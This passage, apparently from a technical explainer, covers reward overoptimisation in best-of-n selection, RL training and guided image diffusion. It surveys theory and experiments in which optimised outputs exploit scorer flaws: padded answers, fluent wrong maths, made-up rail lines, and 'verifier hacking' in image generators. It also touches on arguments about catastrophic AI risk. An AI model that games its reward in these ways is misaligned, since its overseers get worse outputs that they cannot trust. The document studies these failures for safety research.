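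The safe amount of selection can be small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with thick-tailed error, a scorer with a 0.9 correlation with quality may be safe only for keeping the top half of outputs. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping the top 14%, roughly best-of-7, and keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb from a simplified model, but they suggest that a scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how it behaves under strong selection.

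Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws and large errors become rare faster than outstanding quality does, the score becomes a better guide to quality near the top. A scout searching for a hit song might be in this position.

They also tried log-normal error. Quality appeared to rise, fall, and then rise again to a higher level than before, but they could not prove this and warned that their numerical computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, quality must eventually return to its average, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers this case.

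### Light-tailed, independent error

Optimisation works much better when the scorer's errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, average quality under the tilted distribution grows without limit as β approaches zero. The printed theorem does not mention independence, but they say in their discussion that it is needed.

The factor exp(score/β) splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). When the error is independent of quality, the tilt therefore affects quality exactly as it would with a perfect scorer, and the error adds to the KL divergence without making outputs worse.

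Selection also succeeds if large errors become rare faster than any exponential. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, another online post, uses this to advise that, with independent error, you can optimise as hard as you like if the tail is light but should hold back if it is heavy.

Exponential error is a borderline case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection raises average quality to a plateau, after which further selection has no effect. The plateau is 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and 0.58 if it averages 1. The tilted distribution approaches the same plateau as β falls towards the average error. Below that value of β, the distribution no longer exists because its normalising sum is infinite.

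### Error that depends on quality

A real scorer's errors probably aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where they aren't, and light tails are not enough. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others are scored perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so the scorer looks unbiased.

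An output can score 10 by having a quality of 10, which almost never happens, or by having ordinary quality and an error of about 9, which is rare but far more likely. Outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 0.87, but those that score 4 average only 0.29. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality returns to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation instead gives an average that climbs slowly towards 1, because ordinary outputs near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors. The counterexample still works, because average quality stays bounded while the score grows without limit. If only outputs within 0.1 of the average got errors, the limit would be 0.1, which is hardly better than no selection.

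Quality can also end up below the base model's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but worse outputs have errors with thicker tails. Average quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case, in which low-quality outputs are the most likely to have large errors, and quality falls towards its minimum. They find, unexpectedly, that quality falls faster as the score rises if the error's tail is lighter, although higher scores are also harder to reach. The fall in quality is eventually the same for all the tails they consider when measured by the fraction of outputs kept.

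*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes a more familiar kind of dependence. It considers problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and assumes that the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. Wrong answers may have a lower average score but more varied scores, for instance because some are obviously wrong and others are very convincing.

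Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score | Share of answers with this score that are correct | Samples needed for an even chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2 |
| 3.6 | 88% | 22 |
| 5 | 81% | 780 |
| 6 | 60% | 22,000 |
| 7 | 23% | 760,000 |
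| 8 | 3% | 28 million |

Best-of-n improves at first because correct answers score higher on average, and eventually fails because the scores of wrong answers vary more. If both groups' scores varied equally, more samples would always help. If the scores of correct answers varied more, best-of-n would succeed in the end even if correct answers scored lower on average.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

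n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For this example, the formula puts the break-even point at exp(8), or about 3,000 samples. Direct calculation gives tens of thousands, so the formula is only a rough guide, and Yano and colleagues describe it as an approximation. Accuracy peaks at far fewer samples than either figure.

The tilted distribution follows the same pattern. Its share of correct answers peaks at 83% when β is about 0.63 and falls back to 50% when β is about 0.31, at a KL divergence of 8.3 nats. Best-of-n reaches 8.3 nats at about 11,000 samples and is still right more than 60% of the time. With this kind of dependence, best-of-n is therefore more accurate at equal KL divergence, but the two methods are almost equally accurate at equal average scores.

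### Overoptimisation with light tails

Kwa and colleagues used the open reward model Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed error. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear, but still consistent with a light tail. According to the theorems above, if the errors were also independent of quality, pushing the score harder should never make outputs worse. Yet Gao and colleagues had already found that outputs did get worse when they pushed the scores from OpenAI's reward models harder.

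Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains the difference. Pushing for a high score may bring out features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, so the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be the worst. They say it is also possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones didn't, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

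Sampling is a weak test for rare errors. If someone drew 16,000 sentences from the million-sentence example, they would have a 98% chance of missing the bad one, and the scorer would appear reliable. The optimised gibberish is a real case of errors that sampling misses.

Errors too rare to sample can't explain why best-of-n overoptimises. Gao and colleagues used at most 60,000 samples, so best-of-n would almost never have returned such errors. Dependence seems more likely, and it fits their view that their reward models failed on outputs unlike those they were trained on. Heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's models remain possible.

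### What a finite n protects against

When errors are heavy-tailed, the main advantage of best-of-n selection is that it can make any output at most n times as likely. KL divergence limits only the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities. In the power-law example, the model at 0.15 nats made scores above 1,000 ten million times as likely as before. Best-of-n would need at least ten million samples to do that.

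*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives a related bound on the average score under best-of-n. If the chance that a score exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), the average grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and distributions with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed. With θ = 0.5, going from 100 samples to 10,000 makes the bound about four times as large. The result doesn't cover power laws, and a bound on the score is little guide to quality.

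Developers can get the same kind of protection in training by replacing KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. The same work proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite under these heavy tails, where a limit on KL divergence does not.

A finite n limits the chance of a bad output on each request, but bad outputs still add up under heavy use. In the million-sentence example, best-of-100 returns the bad sentence once in 10,000 requests, so a service that answers a million requests a day would return it about 100 times a day.

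## Experiments that push selection and training against a known standard

To find the point where optimising a score further starts to lower quality, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality that nobody has optimised. Human judgement is the natural choice, but plotting average quality at many levels of optimisation pressure takes an enormous number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of people. Other researchers have used problems with checkable answers, and a few have paid for human judges.

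### A reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters and came from earlier OpenAI work on human comparisons. In their experiment, its scores determine which answers count as better. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

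They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter base model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base model's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment on that penalty. PPO limits how much a model changes in each update, but nothing in the unpenalised runs pulled the model back towards the base model. The main results therefore compare selection with unpenalised training.

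### The two curves

Gold scores rose at first and later fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The average gold score R is

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β·ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The β term measures the departure from the straight line that independent, normally distributed error would give. Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mostly to the extremal effect, in which the proxy fails on unusual answers.

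Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

best-of-n: d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β × exp(α/β − 1).

Best-of-n falls back to the base model's quality at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning does so at 2.7 times the d of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The table shows a curve for each method, with constants invented for illustration: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

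| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Quality, best-of-n | Quality, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | out of reach | out of reach | 1.48 |

In this example, best-of-n works best with 150 samples and loses all of its gain only at 24 million. A developer would usually run out of computing power before reaching that number. Computing power does not limit training in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If both that pattern and the fitted curve continue to hold, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one loses the entire gain, whatever the curve's constants are.

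Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data for only up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero, which can't be right for very small changes, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

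Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. Because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small drop in β can move the peak much further out. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and double its height, if the formula held that far out.

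More training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger base model did not exploit a weak scorer sooner. When they optimised a 6-billion-parameter model against the same proxy, it started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. They tested only two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

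### Selection and training compared

Best-of-n improved and overoptimised at a lower KL than reinforcement learning. At equal proxy scores the two looked much alike, though reinforcement learning started worse and peaked higher. The difference per nat of KL may be larger than measured, because Gao and colleagues calculated KL for best-of-n from the usual formula, which gives only an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that best-of-n may therefore offer a better trade-off between score and KL than it appears to.

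Training was therefore not clearly more dangerous at a given score. Its danger is that it reaches very high scores easily.

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. If distances add up and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is β·d·ln k higher than with a single round. In the illustration, splitting the 55-nat run into two rounds would raise quality from 1.5 to 2.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, since it would otherwise predict unlimited quality from enough rounds.

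### The effect of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A penalised run settled at a certain KL, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped there. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL.

The penalty raised the proxy score at each KL. This fits the theory, because the exact optimum of the penalised objective has the highest possible average score for its KL. But the theory doesn't guarantee better quality, and here quality didn't improve, so the proxy score alone would have been misleading.

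Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They also tried reversing a random quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of them.

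With these noisy comparisons and a single proxy, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented the fall in quality but significantly reduced performance. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline may also stop a run before the peak. A developer who knew where the peak was could stop there, but finding it requires measuring true quality.

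Coste and colleagues plot trained models up to a KL of 150, but they estimate KL as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old probabilities. If that ratio covers the whole answer, as their formula suggests, an estimate of 150 means a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats. They caution that this scale differs from the one they use for best-of-n.

Their results also show how hard it is to recognise a safe proxy in advance. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Under best-of-n, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower errors did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out error are equally robust.

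### What the overoptimised answers looked like

You can't tell from a falling gold score whether an output is nonsense or a fluent mistake, but Gao and colleagues give one example of best-of-n with a small proxy, for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
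| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The unselected answer is the closest to nonsense, while those chosen from 100 or more samples are readable but wrong. As Gao and colleagues note, single questions don't follow the average trend closely, and the gold score here ends at its highest point. They don't show answers from their trained models, but they mention that optimised models in other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

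Coste and colleagues show example answers from both methods, again using a single proxy. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 gave the right one but added an irrelevant and garbled claim about flights from San Francisco. The trained model also gave the right airport, but its answer included two made-up commuter rail lines and repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, best-of-n compared it to a sky full of colourful shapes, a fluent answer that explains nothing. The trained model produced sentence after sentence beginning "It is the cloud that is". Coste and colleagues conclude that the proxy seemed to reward long answers regardless of content.

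These samples fit the n-fold limit, which keeps endless repetition rare under selection but not under training. The model was trained with a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.01. The evidence is thin because it comes from two questions and a small model, and the two methods had not reached equal scores.

### What a synthetic standard leaves out

The riddle also shows a weakness in the gold model, which scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so a proxy that preferred the sponge would look less accurate than one that learned the gold model's mistake.

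Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate padding, optimisation will add padding and raise the measured quality, while human readers would see a decline that the experiment does not measure. Errors unique to the gold model instead make the optimised answers look worse than people would find them.

Even accurate predictions of human choices would not capture what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Human judges approved of its behaviour, so a gold model trained on their choices would score it highly. Measuring this failure requires a standard that doesn't depend on the same judgements.

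Human labels are also less consistent than a gold model's, because two people shown the same pair often disagree, while the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested whether this matters. It started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to imitate answers to instructions, used crowdworkers' preferences to train a reward model, and compared best-of-1,024 with PPO, which here included a KL penalty.

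The table gives the share of answers that judges preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. For the last column, language models provided both the training preferences and the final judgements.

| Procedure | Human preferences and judges | Simulated preferences and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

PPO did best in both columns, but each figure has an uncertainty of nearly two percentage points, so its lead over best-of-n is suggestive at most. Length may also explain some of the lead, because PPO often made answers longer and both the human and the simulated judges preferred longer answers.

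When the researchers pushed the reward model's score higher, human approval rose and then fell under both methods. The simulation reproduced this only when they deliberately made its judges inconsistent, by using a pool of 13 simulated annotators and reversing a quarter of the preferences at random. When a single GPT-4 judge provided both the preferences and the evaluation, they saw no overoptimisation, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

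That GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, and another human did so 66% of the time, so the judge's agreement with people did not reveal the problem. GPT-4 was more consistent, however. Its individual judgements differed from the majority of its repeated judgements 10% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then overoptimises sooner.

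Random reversals do not favour any particular kind of bad answer, but with a limited number of comparisons they lead the reward model to score some kinds of answer too high and others too low by chance. Optimisation then finds the ones scored too high. This suggests that Gao and colleagues' perfectly consistent labels delayed overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues likewise found overoptimisation difficult to observe under best-of-n without label noise, at least with 12,500 samples, the most they could run.

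With noisy labels, the decline can start very early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports from the *AlpacaFarm* results that, with a quarter of the labels wrong, best-of-n gets worse beyond 16 samples, which is only 1.8 nats from the base model. Even past its peak, best-of-n can still do better than no selection. With real human preferences, best-of-1,024 was about six points above the imitation model.

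*AlpacaFarm* does not report whether the overoptimised answers were nonsense or merely worse. Its one example of training's effect is an answer listing causes of stress, which grew from a single sentence into a set of numbered explanations.

### Mathematics problems

School mathematics provides an objective standard because the final answer is either right or wrong, even when a scorer overrates a plausible solution.

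*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each training problem, then trained a scorer, called a verifier, to predict which ones reached the correct answer. They used the verifier for best-of-n selection on the test problems.

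When the verifier chose from 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches are more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. With 3,200 solutions, accuracy was highest when about the top 30 voted on the answer, which suggests that the verifier could identify a promising group of solutions but not reliably choose among them.

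The paper does not show solutions from the range where accuracy fell. The mistakes it shows from selecting among 100 solutions are fluent and ordinary. In one problem, two people share 100 dollars and one gets four times as much as the other. The selected solution gives all 100 dollars to the person with the smaller share, and so 400 dollars to the other.

A small informal experiment posted online repeated the test on harder problems. It used classifiers trained to recognise reasoning that led to correct answers, and selected the highest-rated of n attempts by a weak language model. As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell.

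The same experiment then used a deliberately hostile scorer, which combined the classifier's rating with a small preference for reasoning that a stronger model rated as wrong. Correctness dropped a long way before the original classifier's rating fell noticeably, so many attempts must have had nearly equal ratings but very different chances of being right. The setting is artificial, since real scorers aren't usually designed to favour bad answers, and the results cover only whether answers were correct, not what the bad reasoning looked like.

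The problem persists in newer models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and selected among them with a general reward model. The test questions came from GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Problems | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
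| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two newer reward models also showed a rise and fall on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers that are unusual for the reward model, and propose penalising them.

Their example of a bad selection is the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 for a problem about three people's laundry. It reads as a careful, step-by-step solution, but partway through it halves the wrong person's laundry and gets the wrong result.

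This answer also ignored an instruction to give the final number in a particular format. If other selected answers did the same, some may have counted as wrong because the grading program could not find their final number. That might explain part of the collapse on BigBench-Hard, where 1.7% seems very low even for poor reasoning. Ignoring an explicit instruction is still a failure of the scorer, but it is easier to fix than an inability to recognise correct arithmetic.

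### What each method needs from its scorer

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse in training than a less accurate one.

The four-output example helps explain this. Suppose D is the best summary, and the scorer gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The ranking is perfect, so best-of-4 returns D 3.9% of the time, as it did when D scored 10. But the tilted distribution with β = 1 returns D only 1.02% of the time, hardly more than the base model's 1%, because the differences in score are so small. A scorer that put A and B in the wrong order but gave D a large lead would rank the outputs less accurately, but the tilted distribution would return D more often. A lower β would help on this prompt, but it might be far too low for another prompt with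 larger differences in score.

The results of training also depend on how well the reward model matches the model being trained. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, reports that PPO gave similarly good results with every decent reward model, though their benchmark accuracy ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Measured performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the model being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. The comparison does not establish whether the answers became nonsensical or just less useful.

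### How many samples match a training run

Another way to compare the methods is to count how many samples selection needs to reach the score that training achieves. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) did this for models that write programs to draw pictures. It compared later versions of a model with an early version from the same reinforcement learning run, taking the best of n outputs from each.

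The later versions were ahead at every n tested, but the gap narrowed as n grew. Extending the trend lines suggests that the early version would need between 1 million and 100 million samples to catch up. The training took at most 1,000 steps, so selection is not a practical substitute for training on this task.

The same work cites research on mathematics in which the untrained model caught up after only 100 to 1,000 samples. In the coding experiments by Bagirov and colleagues, the untrained model was already ahead at 128 attempts, which is closer to the mathematics result. Mathematics may differ from pictures because an answer is either right or wrong, so one lucky sample is enough, whereas a picture can nearly always be a little better. The estimate for pictures is also an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, so a small bend in the trend would change it greatly.

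The image comparison uses the best score each model can reach, so it measures the power of the two methods rather than their safety.

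## The same comparison in generated images and designed proteins

The 2022 dispute about generated faces began with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay that listed gaps in the case for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI. The essay challenged, among others, an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that human values are fragile. If a designer leaves one component out of a description of what people want, such as their dislike of boredom, the future that best fits the description might be the same pleasant moment repeated for ever.

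### The dispute over generated faces

Grace replied that trained models don't make this kind of mistake. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected images from a website of generated faces, all ordinary, and recalled only one bad failure, a face of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a model trained on many examples makes small errors spread over the whole. If an AI system learned human values as well as these programs learn faces, its errors might be harmless.

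Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, was not persuaded. He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most face-like image possible, the result does not look human. He was concerned with systems that search for whatever best satisfies a goal.

Participants disagreed about which image Soares meant. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the most probable list is all zeros. One participant fed zeros to StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal face. A list of 512 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 almost always has a Euclidean length near 22.6, while the all-zero list has a length of zero, so the generator can evidently handle at least one very untypical input. But the most probable input need not produce the most probable image, so the test doesn't show that face generators avoid the problem seen in text, where the most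 probable outputs are empty or repetitive.

The other candidate was the image that a face classifier scores highest. Nobody expected that image to look human, but several participants objected that face generators don't work this way. The generators sample from a learned distribution, and more computing power makes the samples more realistic without making them more extreme. On this view, Soares was describing an older technique that people had abandoned because it gave bad pictures.

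The answer was that people rarely want a typical output. Someone who wants an excellent essay gains little from a program that writes typical ones. They need a scorer that stays reliable when a search optimises heavily for its score, and that is much harder to build than a program that imitates ordinary essays.

Those who favoured sampling replied that a generator can be combined with a scorer to sample from the distribution of good essays instead of all essays. Their opponents accepted that this works better than maximising the score alone, and compared it to training with a KL penalty. But they argued that the penalty keeps outputs normal by lowering their quality. Faces are common in photographs, so a generator can produce a good face without moving far from its training data. One participant predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish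 faces, or none, however carefully a classifier guided it. An excellent plan for the future might be as far from a generator's training data as faces would be in that example.

How much quality is lost by keeping outputs normal depends on how rare the good ones are. Restricting a model to its best one essay in a million gives a KL divergence from the base model of only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the base model could have written every essay that remains. If a perfect scorer could identify those essays, quality and normality would not conflict. The objection is much stronger when good outputs are so rare that the base model would practically never write one.

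The best reply from those who favoured sampling was that a guided generator with a weak scorer is unlikely to produce a grotesque face. It is more likely to produce a realistic picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy person. They proposed retraining the scorer continually as the generator improves. Their opponents doubted that this would be enough, because even careful human judges can mistake a convincing fake for the real thing.

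The two sides were largely describing different components, the generator and the scorer. Grace's faces are evidence that a generator can learn a complicated distribution without leaving out anything obvious, but they don't show much about whether a scorer stays reliable when something searches for its maximum. In the GAN (generative adversarial network) behind such faces, the generator learns to raise the score it gets from a second network, the discriminator, which learns at the same time to tell generated pictures from photographs. One participant predicted that if developers froze the discriminator and went on training the generator, the faces would become strange. If that is right, the faces look normal partly because the discriminator keeps learning to detect flaws in the generator's latest pictures.

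### Maximising a classifier

The older technique that participants had in mind was *DeepDream*, which Google engineers published in 2015. It starts with a picture and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activity of an image classifier. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise this activity, and repeats. The results were famous for eyes and dogs' faces growing out of clouds and buildings. Later versions added penalties for rough textures or used a generator to keep the picture realistic.

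A classifier can be accurate on photographs and still be a poor guide for such a search. To tell dogs from cats, it needs to learn only how they differ, not what makes a photograph look real.

A simple calculation shows how much more pressure this search applies than selection does. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose that increasing a number by 1 would raise the score by 0.01 for some numbers and lower it by 0.01 for others. Changing every number by 0.01 in its favourable direction is barely visible, but it raises the score by 19.7 points. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the score changes by about 0.04. Picking the best of 100 random changes raises the score by 0.11, and the best of a million by about 0.22. Real classifiers aren't this simple, but the calculation explains why a gradient search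 finds flaws that selection almost never reaches.

### Guided diffusion

Most current image generators are *diffusion models*. They start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture. *Guidance* pushes each step towards pictures that fit a request, such as "a dog".

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, write the intended result as

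p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w.

Here p(x | c) is the generator's probability of image x given request c, p(c | x) is a classifier's probability that x fits the request, and w is the guidance weight. This is the tilted distribution from KL-penalised training, where the score is the log of the classifier's probability and β = 1/w.

This score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. A nonsense image with the maximum score therefore beats a sensible image rated 0.99 by only 0.01. The table shows the effect for an invented generator asked for images of dogs. The classifier gives a probability of 0.60 to images of distant or half-hidden dogs, 0.90 to clear ones, 0.99 to posed close-ups, and 1 to a nonsense image that the generator produces once in 10,000 tries.

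| w | Distant or half-hidden | Clear | Posed close-up | Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 40% | 47% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 60% | 39% | 0.04% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 3.3% | 97% | 0.2% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 87% | 13% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

As the weight w increases, the pictures lose their variety long before most of them turn into nonsense. At w = 50, nearly every picture is a posed close-up, but the glitch is still rare. A developer who raised the weight step by step would probably notice the sameness first.

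Moderate guidance has been very useful in practice. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a classifier to guide a diffusion model that had no information about the requested class. With a guidance weight of 1, which should have been enough in theory, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they did not look like members of that class. Increasing the weight to 10 raised that probability to nearly 100% and produced recognisable images, so pushing harder on an imperfect scorer improved true quality here. They also found that stronger guidance made images more faithful but less varied, as in the table.

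Most generators now use *classifier-free guidance*, which needs no separate classifier. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the request and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Jiao and colleagues point out, citing earlier work, that this does not sample exactly from the formula above, because the exaggerated predictions need not match any real process of adding noise. Very strong guidance is known to produce harsh contrast and oversaturated colours, which one would not expect from the formula alone if the generator was trained on normal photographs. As in the training of language models, a procedure that only approximates a safe target can still produce unsafe results.

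### Choosing among images or following the gradient

Selection can target the guided distribution without using guidance. Jiao and colleagues apply soft best-of-n to images, choosing among n draws with probability proportional to p(c | x)^w. The output converges to the guided distribution as n grows, whereas classifier-free guidance does not sample from it exactly. With n fixed, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n as w grows.

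With a finite n, selection also can't make any image more than n times as likely as before. In the dog example at w = 1,000, the exact guided distribution returns the glitch 96% of the time, while soft best-of-100 returns it at most 1% of the time. At w = 10, the guided distribution makes no image more than 4.3 times as likely as before, so a few dozen samples would come close to that distribution. However, the result is purely theoretical and assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct.

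A third option is to keep the generator as it is and adjust the random noise it starts from. The generator can be relied on to produce a realistic picture only when the noise is like the noise it normally receives. Suppose the noise consists of 16,384 random numbers and the score rises steadily in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 across random draws.

| Procedure | Gain in score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
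|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Random noise plus a fixed push of 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Noise turned entirely towards the higher score | 128 | not comparable |

The small push gives exactly the tilted distribution, so following the gradient is not harmful in itself, but the danger is that nothing makes the search stop there. Noise of this size has a typical length of 128, and a search can turn the noise entirely in the favourable direction without changing that length. A check on the length would not detect this, although sampling would need about e⁸¹⁹² draws to reach such a score. A real score would not keep rising steadily over that distance, and the search would rely on the scorer and the generator in a region where neither has been useful.

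Experiments with image generators show failures from both optimisation and best-of-n selection. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, followed the scorer's gradient and sometimes got images that scored highly but no longer resembled the generator's normal output. They reduced the problem by penalising improbable noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for good starting noise without gradients and found that picking the best of many random draws also took on the scorer's biases and reduced variety, which they called verifier hacking. The best-of-n failure looks milder, as the n-fold limit would suggest, but the studies used different models and scorers, so they don't show how the methods compare at equal scores.

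### Polished images that ignore the request

Image generators can produce polished images that don't match the prompt, much as language models can produce fluent text that gets an undeserved high score. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) document many examples. They studied image generators and reward models trained on people's preferences, using 300 prompts asking for things most people would not call attractive, such as blur, deep shadow or clashing colours.

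One test edited the same face to show different emotions and checked whether reward models gave a higher score to the image with the emotion the prompt requested. A random choice would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
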